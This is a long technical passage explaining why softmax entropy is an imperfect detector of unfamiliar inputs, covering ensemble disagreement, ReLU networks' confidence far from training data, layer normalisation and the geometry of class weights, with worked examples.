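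Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens. At a point in the gap, suppose the five networks give label 1 these probabilities:

| Network | Probability of label 1 | Softmax entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The average probability is 0.502, so the predictive entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. The five networks' softmax entropies average 0.43 bits, which leaves 0.57 bits of mutual information. At an ambiguous point, all five networks might give 0.50, in which case the predictive entropy is also 1 bit but the mutual information is 0.

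An engineer who had trained only network 1 would see an entropy of 0.08 bits in the gap and accept the prediction. Network 3 would give the same input the highest possible entropy. The networks could have the same training loss, so the engineer could not tell from the loss which one they had trained.

Entropy where there are no data also varies between larger networks. Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and measured their softmax entropy on images of house numbers. The distribution of entropies varied considerably from network to network.

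### Disagreement forces a reversal

Mukhoti and colleagues also prove a general result, their Proposition 5.2, about how an ensemble and its members rank two inputs. Write H(x) for the ensemble's predictive entropy, I(x) for its mutual information and Hₘ(x) for the softmax entropy of member m. Suppose the ensemble disagrees more about x₁ than about x₂, with

I(x₁) > I(x₂) + δ

for some δ ≥ 0, and the two predictive entropies differ by at most ε. Then at least one member satisfies

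Hₘ(x₁) < Hₘ(x₂) − (δ − ε)

If δ ≥ ε, this member gives x₁ a lower softmax entropy than x₂, even though x₁ has more epistemic uncertainty.

The proof needs only the entropy identity, by which the average member entropy A(x) equals H(x) − I(x). Subtracting the averages at the two inputs gives

A(x₁) − A(x₂) = [H(x₁) − H(x₂)] − [I(x₁) − I(x₂)] < ε − δ

Suppose that no member satisfied the claimed inequality. Every member would then have Hₘ(x₁) ≥ Hₘ(x₂) − (δ − ε). Averaging over the members would give A(x₁) − A(x₂) ≥ ε − δ, which contradicts the line above, so at least one member must satisfy the claimed inequality. For an infinite collection of possible trained networks, the same argument shows that the set of networks satisfying it has positive probability.

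In the invented example, x₁ is the point in the gap and x₂ is the ambiguous point. Their predictive entropies are practically equal, but their mutual information differs by 0.57 bits. Four of the five networks give x₁ a lower entropy than x₂, and the fifth gives both an entropy of 1 bit.

The identity also gives a minimum for how many members reverse the order. With K classes, a member's entropies at two inputs can differ by at most log₂ K, so the share of members with lower entropy at x₁ is at least

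[A(x₂) − A(x₁)] / log₂ K

In the example, this is 57%, or at least three of five networks. With ten classes, the same difference in average entropy would guarantee a reversal in only 17% of networks. With more classes, the disagreement has to be larger before we can conclude much about a typical network.

### What the proposition leaves open

The proposition does not show that every network fails. It compares inputs with similar predictive entropy, so it also does not show that entropy is uninformative on average. Most familiar inputs in a clean data set are not ambiguous. Suppose all five networks give label 1 a probability of 0.99 for such an input. Its average softmax entropy is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.43 bits for the point in the gap. Four of the five networks give the point in the gap a higher entropy than this input, and the fifth gives both the same entropy.

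Entropy can still give good average results on benchmarks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 94% for detecting house numbers by softmax entropy, averaged over 25 training runs. The entropy distributions differed between networks, but house numbers still tended to have higher entropy than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The proposition also requires the ensemble's members to disagree, and Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen with all architectures. In their test on two interlocking half-moons, an ensemble of three networks had high predictive entropy only along the decision boundary, as a single network did. They suggest that the data were so simple that all the networks generalised in the same way. Because the networks did not disagree in the empty regions, the proposition does not apply there, even though the softmax entropy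 was low.

The training loss does not constrain the output in regions without data, so a network can also be suitably uncertain there. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often converge towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. With cross-entropy loss and equally common classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability, which is the maximum-entropy output. This tendency could make entropy useful for many unfamiliar inputs, but the loss does not enforce it.

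### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Standard image collections contain few ambiguous images, so experiments on them rarely test whether entropy can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues built the Dirty-MNIST data set to test this. Half of it is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other half is artificial digits that could plausibly have more than one label.

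To make an ambiguous digit, they started with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They mixed the codes of two different digits and decoded the mixture into an image somewhere between the two. They gave each image several labels, drawn at random according to the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of existing digit classifiers. To remove junk, they discarded images with unsuitable mutual information, then selected from the rest so that each class covered a wide range of entropies. This produced 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They then added the same numbers of ordinary digits, which doubled both sets.

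They then discarded the classifiers that had supplied the labels and trained three new networks of different designs on the combined set. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In all three networks, ordinary digits mostly had low entropy and ambiguous digits had higher entropy. The clothing images had entropies across the whole range, overlapping heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. The ambiguity is partly artificial, because networks, not people, decided which labels were plausible. But all three new networks had high entropy on the most ambiguous digits, as they should if they had learned the label frequencies.

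The AUROC for telling clothing from digits by softmax entropy was between 83% and 84% for all three networks. Half the familiar images are ordinary digits and half are ambiguous ones, so this figure is the average of the AUROCs against each half. The AUROC against ordinary digits can't exceed 100%, so the AUROC against ambiguous digits must be at least 66%. It is also at most about 84% if clothing is easier to tell from ordinary digits than from ambiguous ones. Clothing therefore tended to have higher entropy than ambiguous digits. Mukhoti and colleagues call the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar images indistinguishable, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

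The overlap is still a serious problem for an entropy threshold. If nearly all the high-entropy images in the familiar set are ambiguous digits, a monitor that accepts 95% of familiar images has to accept about 90% of the ambiguous ones. It then also accepts any picture of clothing with entropy in the same range. Lowering the threshold would catch more clothing but would also flag many digits that closely resemble the training data. A better-trained network would not remove this conflict, because the correct entropy of an ambiguous digit is high. The limitation is in using entropy as the score, since a measure of density in the feature space of one of the three networks separated clothing from digits almost perfectly.

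Mukhoti and colleagues use the entropy identity to explain why the conflict does not show up on cleaner benchmarks. If aleatoric uncertainty is known to be low, high predictive entropy must come mostly from epistemic uncertainty, so it is a good sign of an unfamiliar input. This reasoning does not apply to ambiguous digits, because their aleatoric uncertainty is high.

Li and colleagues later found a similar overlap in ordinary photographs. They used ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, in which human annotators identified many photographs containing objects from more than one class. Across several networks, including one pretrained on internet-scale data, these photographs had much higher uncertainty on average than other familiar ones. Scores based on the logits separated them from photographs of classes missing from ImageNet with an AUROC of only around 60%.

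They also found unfamiliar images with low uncertainty. For striped surfaces in a collection of texture images, the same kinds of score performed about as well as chance, and the networks' uncertainty had almost the same distribution as on ImageNet photographs.

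## What a ReLU network predicts far from its data

The training loss does not determine a classifier's output in regions without data, but the network's architecture limits it. In a ReLU network, the gap between the top two logits eventually grows in proportion to distance along almost every straight line out from the origin. Entropy falls roughly exponentially as this gap grows, so it tends to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this under a mild condition on the weights in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

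### One affine map for each region

An affine map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies an affine map and then sets all negative results to zero. For a given input, every hidden unit is therefore either on, in which case it passes its value along unchanged, or off, in which case it outputs zero. Switching units off has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix S with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With L hidden layers, the logits are then

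f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W_{L+1} S_L W_L ··· S₁ W₁

Here W₁ to W_{L+1} are the weight matrices of the layers, and a is the total contribution of the biases. The on–off pattern depends on x, but all inputs with the same pattern have the same V and a. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it applies one of finitely many affine maps to each input.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, determined by whether its value before the ReLU is positive, and the polytope contains the inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. It is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein and colleagues point out that convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, preserve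 this structure. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, is also affine after training because it then uses fixed averages.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Unit A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), unit B computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and their outputs serve directly as the logits of classes A and B. The diagonals x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁ divide the plane into four quarters:

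| Quarter | Units that are on | Logits of A and B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A and B | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2x₂ |
| Top | A | x₁ + x₂ and 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Bottom | B | 0 and x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| Left | none | 0 and 0 | 0 |

### Every ray ends in one region

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin and passes through x. Hein and colleagues show in Lemma 3.1 that every ray eventually enters one polytope and stays there. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a polytope therefore cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually stay in one.

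In the example, each ray from the origin stays in one quarter, so it never changes region. If the hidden units had biases, the borders between regions would no longer all pass through the origin, and a ray could cross several regions before reaching its last one.

### Certainty along almost every ray

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues requires that no two rows of the matrix V are identical in any region. Each row belongs to one class, so the condition means that no two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Under this condition, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows, for every input x outside a set of zero volume.

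To prove it, take the last region on the ray through x and write vₖ for row k of its matrix V. The logit of class k at αx is

α (vₖ·x) + aₖ

Let m be the class with the largest value of vₖ·x, and let gₖ = (vₘ − vₖ)·x be its lead over class k. The probability of class m is

pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αgₖ + aₖ − aₘ))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. If every lead gₖ is positive, each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and pₘ tends to 1.

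The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest value. Classes j and k tie only if (vⱼ − vₖ)·x = 0. Because the rows vⱼ and vₖ differ, the solutions form a flat surface through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so these surfaces together also have zero volume.

Entropy therefore tends to zero, because it is a continuous function of the probabilities and equals zero when one class has probability one. Once α is large, it falls roughly in proportion to α exp(−gα), where g is the top class's smallest lead over any other class. Doubling the distance approximately squares the runner-up's probability, apart from a constant factor. Dividing the logits by a temperature T > 1 replaces g by g/T, so the entropy falls more slowly but still tends to zero.

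The proof doesn't depend on the training data, so the result also holds for a network with random weights. Training affects which class ends up with the highest probability along a ray and how quickly this happens.

### The example network at increasing distances

On the ray through (1, 0.5), which lies in the right quarter, the logit difference is 2x₂ = α. The entropy is 0.84 bits at (1, 0.5), 0.06 bits at (5, 2.5), and about 0.00000006 bits at (20, 10).

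The ray through (1, 0) is one of the exceptions. The rows of V are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0), so the two classes tie at every distance and the entropy stays at 1 bit. This ray is the decision boundary in the right quarter. On the neighbouring ray through (1, 0.01), the logit difference is 0.02α, so the entropy falls, but it drops below 0.5 bits only when α reaches about 105. The band around the boundary where the entropy exceeds 0.5 bits has a constant width of 2.09, so at a distance of 100 from the origin it covers only about 0.3% of all directions.

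In the left quarter, both hidden units are off, so both rows of V are (0, 0). The theorem's condition therefore fails, and the entropy is 1 bit at any distance. This exception covers a fourth of all directions. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it, unless its output were constant. They add that it is completely open how training could enforce the condition.

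The high entropy in the left quarter also depends on details unrelated to missing data. If the last layer gave class A a bias of 3, the logit difference there would be 3 and the entropy 0.28 bits at every distance. Adding the output of a third hidden unit, ReLU(−x₁), to the logit of class A would have a larger effect. This unit is on throughout the left quarter and would make the logit difference there −x₁, so the entropy at (−10, 0) would fall from 1 bit to 0.0007 bits. If no training example has a negative x₁, the unit does not change the training loss.

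### Scaling noise images

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on a small convolutional network trained on the MNIST digits and on residual networks trained on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all with weight decay. For each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest factor α ≥ 1 by which they had to multiply the image for the network to give some class a probability of at least 99.9%. With ten classes, the entropy is then at most 0.015 bits.

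Most of the scaled images are not valid, because they have pixel values above the maximum of 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also set every value above 1 to exactly 1 and counted how many of the resulting images still had a top-class probability above 95%. They repeated both tests on networks that they had also trained to be uncertain on noise and on the most confidently classified inputs near that noise.

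| Training data | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, noise training | Confident when projected back, ordinary training | Confident when projected back, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, moderate scaling factors were enough to make the network confident, and it stayed confident on nearly all the images after projection. The projected images are still noise, but they look different from the originals. At a factor of 8.1, projection sets every pixel whose original value was above 0.12 to 1, so about 88% of the values are at their maximum.

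The effect predicted by the theorem remained after noise training, although on MNIST the median factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵, a scale no practical input would reach. On CIFAR-100, the median factor did not change, but the share of confident projected images fell from 99.8% to zero. The training noise was within the range of valid images, so it could make the network uncertain there without changing how quickly it became certain outside that range.

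Networks can also make confident predictions on noise without large scaling factors. Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise images and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, searching for the most confident prediction. For networks with ordinary training, the search raised the average top-class probability from between 0.46 and 0.83, depending on the data set, to 1.000 on all four data sets. Such inputs are easy to find with a search, but they are not necessarily typical. Before the search, top-class probability separated MNIST digits from the noise with an AUROC of 99.8%, although the figure for CIFAR-100 was only 67%.

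### Networks that return to equal probabilities

Other kinds of classifier become uncertain far from the data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the N training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The number cₖₗ is the weight of training example l for class k, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all examples, every exponential is almost zero, so the logits are almost equal.

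Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |cⱼₗ − cₖₗ| over all pairs of classes j and k. No two logits can then differ by more than A exp(−γr²). With K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

For example, with two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough. Beyond that distance, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51, and the entropy is at least 0.9997 bits.

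An RBF network's entropy therefore does respond to missing data, although it is just as high for a familiar input on the decision boundary.

Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial answer. It adds an extra class to the network's output and proves that the original classes can then no longer reach arbitrarily high confidence. In ReLU networks, the extra class outweighs the original ones far from the data. If it gets nearly all the probability, the entropy over all the classes is again close to zero, so a monitor would need to use the extra class's probability instead.

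### When only one feature grows

Scaling an image multiplies all its pixel values, but in a table of patient data a single wrong value is more plausible. Suppose a network expects body weight in kilograms, and the training patients have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. If someone enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in grams, the value of 70,000 lies about 4,660 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the slopes of two logits in the outermost region differ by only 0.01 per standard deviation, the mistake changes the difference between the logits by about 47, which usually leaves almost no entropy.

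Ulmer and Cinà adapted the theorem to the case where one feature x_d grows in magnitude while the others stay fixed. By the same convexity argument, the input again ends up in a single polytope. There, the logit of class k is x_d times the class's entry in column d of V, plus a constant. Proposition 2 assumes that V has no zero entries and that column d has no duplicate entries. The feature's starting value must also be nonzero, because they scale it by multiplication. Under these conditions, the probability of one class tends to 1, and the entropy tends to zero. That class is the one with the largest entry in column d if the starting value is positive, and the one with the smallest entry if it is negative.

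The condition on zeros is stricter than necessary, since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If x₂ grows from the point (1, 0.5) in the example network, the input enters the top quarter, where V has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The proposition does not cover this case, but the logit difference, x₁ + x₂, keeps growing, and the entropy falls from 0.025 bits at (1, 5) to 0.0003 bits at (1, 10).

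Duplicate entries matter more. If x₁ grows from (1, 0.5) instead, the input stays in the right quarter, where both entries in the column for x₁ are 1. Both logits rise at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. The input moves parallel to the decision boundary, and the entropy stays at 0.84 bits however large x₁ becomes. Ulmer and Cinà use this exception to explain the strips along the boundaries in their maps, where the uncertainty is not constant. If a boundary is not parallel to the axis of the growing feature, the input eventually leaves the strip.

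The exception occurs because the two entries in V are equal. Ulmer and Cinà attribute it to zero entries, but V has none in the right quarter. The same example contradicts their Proposition 1, that the probabilities become insensitive to small changes in the input if V has no zero entries. At (x₁, 0.5), a small increase in x₂ raises the probability of class A at a rate of 0.39 per unit, for every x₁ above 0.5. The conclusion that one class wins therefore depends on the additional condition in Proposition 2.

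Ulmer and Cinà expect their assumption to fail only rarely. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points had a matrix V with at least one zero entry, and all of these points lay in a single outer polytope. They also extend the analysis to ensembles, whose members can predict different classes.

### Bounded images and unbounded measurements

Both theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so Theorem 3.1 does not directly apply to valid images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. The networks' confidence on projected noise was found by experiment and does not follow from the theorem. One can also object that scaled noise is unlike the unfamiliar images that classifiers usually receive.

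Many tabular features, such as prices, concentrations and sensor readings, have no upper limit in the data format, so a wrong unit or a faulty sensor can produce very large values. The theorems are more relevant to these features, unless the system checks or clips its inputs first. They do not help with categorical features such as blood type, whose values cannot grow, and Ulmer and Cinà identify these as an open case.

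The limit also doesn't determine what happens at moderate distances, so it is compatible with the finding that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests a reason based on the theory of very wide networks. With many input dimensions, the function that determines how training examples influence a ReLU network's predictions is approximately constant for inputs of relatively small magnitude. Many of these inputs may still be unfamiliar. A network could therefore give nearly constant predictions across the unfamiliar images that occur in practice and still become certain when inputs are large enough.

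Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested ReLU networks at large but finite distances, using synthetic data with two unbounded features. In one of their data sets, fewer than one point in a million lies more than 80 units from the centre. The test distances were 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the class probability across an ensemble or across dropout runs, rather than as entropy, and it was approximately zero in both ranges.

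Confident predictions can be correct at such distances. The formula that Grefsrud and colleagues used to generate this data set gives the less likely class a probability of about 1 in 10 billion at a distance of 100, so a network that extrapolates with confidence gets the label right. However, it would extrapolate in the same way if the true pattern changed beyond the training data, and neither its entropy nor the spread would reveal the change.

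### Smooth activations

ReLU is no longer the only common activation function. A tanh unit, for example, has an output between −1 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, the logits approach constants along every ray, so the entropy also approaches a constant, which depends on the weights. If 100 tanh units each contribute up to 0.1 to the logit difference, the difference can reach 10, where the entropy is about 0.0007 bits.

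The GELU, which many transformers use, is a smooth function close to the ReLU. It approaches zero for large negative inputs and the input itself for large positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that results about ReLU networks do not automatically extend to smooth activations. When Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network trained to predict a number, its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. This is possible because different hidden units can respond to opposite directions.

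The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to networks that use the GELU, because the GELU never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.17. If we replace every ReLU in a network with a GELU and keep the weights, the output of each unit in the first hidden layer changes by at most 0.17. Each later layer multiplies the changes it receives by fixed weights and adds at most 0.17 per unit, so every logit changes by at most some constant C for any input. If the top class leads by roughly gα in the ReLU network, its lead in the GELU network is smaller by at most 2C and still grows without limit. The GELU network's entropy therefore tends to zero along every ray where the ReLU network's does.

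### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation changes the behaviour far from the data more fundamentally. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. If all the activations grow in proportion to α, their mean and standard deviation do too, so α cancels.

Layer normalisation turns any two unequal numbers into 1 and −1. Applied to the two hidden units of the example network, it gives a logit difference of 2 and an entropy of 0.53 bits at every distance along the ray through (1, 0.5). The entropy no longer tends to zero, but it does not indicate distance, since it is the same at (20, 10) as at (1, 0.5). If the last layer multiplied the logits by 5, the entropy would be 0.0007 bits everywhere on the ray.

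If the whole signal passes through a layer normalisation step, the logits are bounded for any fixed weights, but the bound depends on those weights. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss, a single layer normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded when averaged over random initial weights. Without one, some training sets make this average grow without limit. They also proved that a low training loss alone does not guarantee a bound that holds across weights, because even a network with layer normalisation can have weights that minimise the loss and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

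Their experiments test regression rather than classification. On one-dimensional toy data, the predictions of networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the training points, while those of networks with it levelled off. They also trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. Adding one layer normalisation step raised the share of variance explained on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50, although networks with and without it performed almost equally well on small proteins.

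This guarantee does not carry over directly to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. On separable data their weights can keep growing, so there is no converged network for the theorem to apply to.

Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before the last layer, which limits their logits for any input. With 768 features, and without the optional rescaling, the normalised vector is at most √768, or about 27.7, long. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by as much as 27.7. With two classes, a difference that large gives an entropy of less than a billionth of a bit.

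## Why entropy still detects many unfamiliar images

In the two-class Gaussian example, entropy does worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If these inputs are spread evenly over the square from −10 to 10, they are on average 5 units from the decision boundary, compared with about 2 for familiar points. Most of them therefore get lower entropy than a typical familiar point, and the AUROC is about 20%.

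Entropy works much better in trained image classifiers. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax scores (entropy or top-class probability) detect unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99% across data sets and network designs. This puzzled them, because a score that cannot reflect epistemic uncertainty should stay near 50%. Methods designed to capture this uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues attribute the scores' performance to both how trained networks arrange classes in feature space and how deep layers respond to unfamiliar images.

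### Evenly spread class weights

With two classes, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images flags only images that fall in a band around the decision boundary. The band's width depends on where the network places the familiar images. In the Gaussian example, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, the band is 0.85 wide. If a network mapped the classes to clusters with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same centres, the band would be 3.67 wide, and an unfamiliar image could land almost anywhere between the two clusters and still be flagged.

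Cross-entropy training favours tight clusters that are far apart. Pearce and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space, all the class centres are equally far from the origin, and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. The loss is lowest when every cloud is very small and lies in the direction of its own class's weight vector. The biases are then zero, and the K weight vectors have equal length c, sum to zero and form the same angle θ with one another. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives

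0 = ‖Σₖ wₖ‖² = Kc² + K(K − 1)c² cos θ

and therefore cos θ = −1/(K − 1). With two classes, the weight vectors point in opposite directions. With three they are 120° apart, with ten about 96°, and with 1,000 they are almost at right angles. This arrangement requires at least K − 1 features, which most networks have.

Pearce and colleagues measured the last-layer weights in networks of several designs and found them reasonably close to this ideal. The main difference was that related classes, such as dog breeds, had weight vectors closer together than the formula predicts.

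An example with three classes and two features shows why even spacing helps. Suppose every weight vector has length 1 and every familiar image has a feature vector of length 10 in the direction of its class's weight vector. If the weight vectors are 120° apart, familiar images have an entropy of about 0.00001 bits. An unfamiliar image with a feature vector half as long in one of these directions has 0.014 bits, so a threshold just above the familiar values detects it. If two of the weight vectors are instead only 60° apart and the third points directly away from the midpoint between them, familiar images of the two neighbouring classes have 0.058 bits, and the threshold has to be higher to accept them. An unfamiliar image with a feature vector of length 5 in the direction of the third class has only 0.003 bits, so it goes undetected.

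To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last-layer weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three classes of handwritten digits. All versions classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or normally trained last-layer weights reached a high AUROC for recognising clothing images as unfamiliar. The experiment covers only one easy task, with three training runs per arrangement, but it separates the effect of the weights from the effect of accuracy.

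### Weak and unusual features

Evenly spaced classes are not enough to explain the high scores. Pearce and colleagues also trained a small network on two-dimensional points, and it gave distant points low entropy even though its classes were well spaced. Unfamiliar images must also land in the uncertain region, which they attribute to the way deep networks filter their inputs.

A deep network trained on labels tends to keep the features that distinguish the training classes and discard the rest. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the pattern in its weights. A picture of a shirt contains few of the patterns that distinguish digits, so the units of a digit classifier tend to respond weakly to it. Some of these patterns may still appear by chance, but rarely in the combinations that occur in digits.

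Both effects change the logits. If we ignore the biases, the logit of class k is

zₖ = wₖ·h = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where h is the feature vector and θₖ is the angle between h and the weight vector of class k. Weak responses reduce the norm ‖h‖, and unusual combinations reduce the largest cosine.

The norm ‖h‖ acts like an inverse temperature. Halving it halves every logit, as a temperature of 2 would. But the norm varies from input to input, unlike the temperature, so unfamiliar images can move up the entropy ranking if their features have smaller norms.

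The following values are for ten evenly spread classes with weight vectors of length 1. The part of h that does not point towards the top class is at right angles to all the weight vectors, so the top class's logit is (10/9) ‖h‖ cos θ higher than every other logit.

| Features | Norm | Largest cosine | Top probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar image | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 0.006 |
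| Half as strong | 5 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Unusual combination | 10 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Both | 5 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 2.33 |

A feature vector can also have a large norm but point halfway between two classes. At a norm of 10, the two classes get equal probability and the entropy is about 1 bit.

With zero biases, a smaller feature norm reduces the top probability for any arrangement of the weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues show that if the weight vectors are evenly spaced, reducing the largest cosine between the features and any weight vector also reduces the top probability for two and three classes, and approximately for many classes. This can fail when the spacing is uneven. In their counterexample, the weight vectors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Moving the features from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.44) reduces the largest cosine from 1 to 0.9, but the top probability rises from 0.665 to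 0.700 and the entropy falls from 1.20 to 1.17 bits.

In trained ResNet-18 networks, unfamiliar images tended to have smaller norms and lower maximum cosines than familiar ones. Depth also seems to strengthen the filtering. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC for recognising the other data set kept rising.

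Pearce and colleagues also looked for the inputs that a digit classifier is most certain about. They shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images, and randomly sampled 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of them. The five most confidently classified images for each digit were noisy but contained shapes resembling that digit. This suggests that high confidence usually requires some of the right features. The evidence is limited because the team judged the images by eye and sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Random sampling can also miss inputs that a deliberate search would find, such as the noise images that Hein and colleagues adjusted until networks were certain of them.

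Little of this filtering can happen in two-dimensional examples, because the features are hardly more than the coordinates. The easiest way to create a distant point is to scale up a familiar one, which also scales up its features. For example, the point (10, 0) is the class centre (2, 0) multiplied by five. But an unfamiliar photograph has the same range of pixel values as a familiar one, so it usually differs in content rather than scale.

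### Extrapolation and feature collapse

Pearce and colleagues also measured why softmax scores miss unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five collections of small images and used the other four as unfamiliar data. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training images' features and scored each input by how low its density was under that mixture.

Entropy and feature density use the same features, so the difference between their AUROCs indicates how much is lost when the features are reduced to class probabilities. Some of this loss comes from extrapolation, in which unfamiliar features fall beyond the familiar clusters, where entropy is low. The rest comes from ambiguous familiar images, which raise the entropy threshold. Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between feature density's AUROC and 100% to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar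 features.

| Training data | Entropy AUROC (%) | Feature density AUROC (%) | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity (points) | Lost to feature overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

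The published table lists the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, but the correct value is 10.7, based on both the subtraction and the column mean. The caption also wrongly gives softmax saturation as the main cause of failure. Saturation occurs when the top probability rounds to exactly 1, which makes many inputs tie. In the table, none of the ResNet-18 losses are due to saturation.

Feature overlap therefore accounts for more of the loss on average than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, although the reverse is true for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The split is approximate. Any error in the density estimate counts as overlap, which makes the 7.4 points for overlap too high. But Pearce and colleagues tuned the density estimate for its AUROC, which may make the 4.2 points for extrapolation and ambiguity too high.

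Feature overlap results from feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Suppose a network distinguishes lemons from limes by a single feature, how yellow the picture is. A picture of a yellow taxi gets the same feature value as a lemon, so it also gets the same logits and the same entropy. The taxi is far from any training picture in input space but close to many of them in feature space. No score calculated from these features alone, including entropy and density, can separate it from the lemons.

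Collapse and filtering both occur because training rewards a network for discarding information that does not help to distinguish the classes. Entropy tends to be high for an unfamiliar image that lacks the features the network keeps, but it is low if the image happens to have them, as the taxi has the right colour. In one of Pearce and colleagues' tests, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

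Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on ordinary and ambiguous digits. In two of them, clothing images and digits had overlapping feature densities, a sign of collapse. The third combined shortcut connections between layers with a limit on how strongly each layer can stretch its input, which is meant to keep different inputs apart in feature space.

### Networks with pre-training

Pearce and colleagues expected pre-training to reduce collapse, because a network that has learned many categories needs more varied features. They fine-tuned an EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet on each of five collections in turn (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves), using the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy reached an average AUROC of 99.5%, ranging from 98.2% for bean leaves to 100% for pets, and feature density reached 100.0%.

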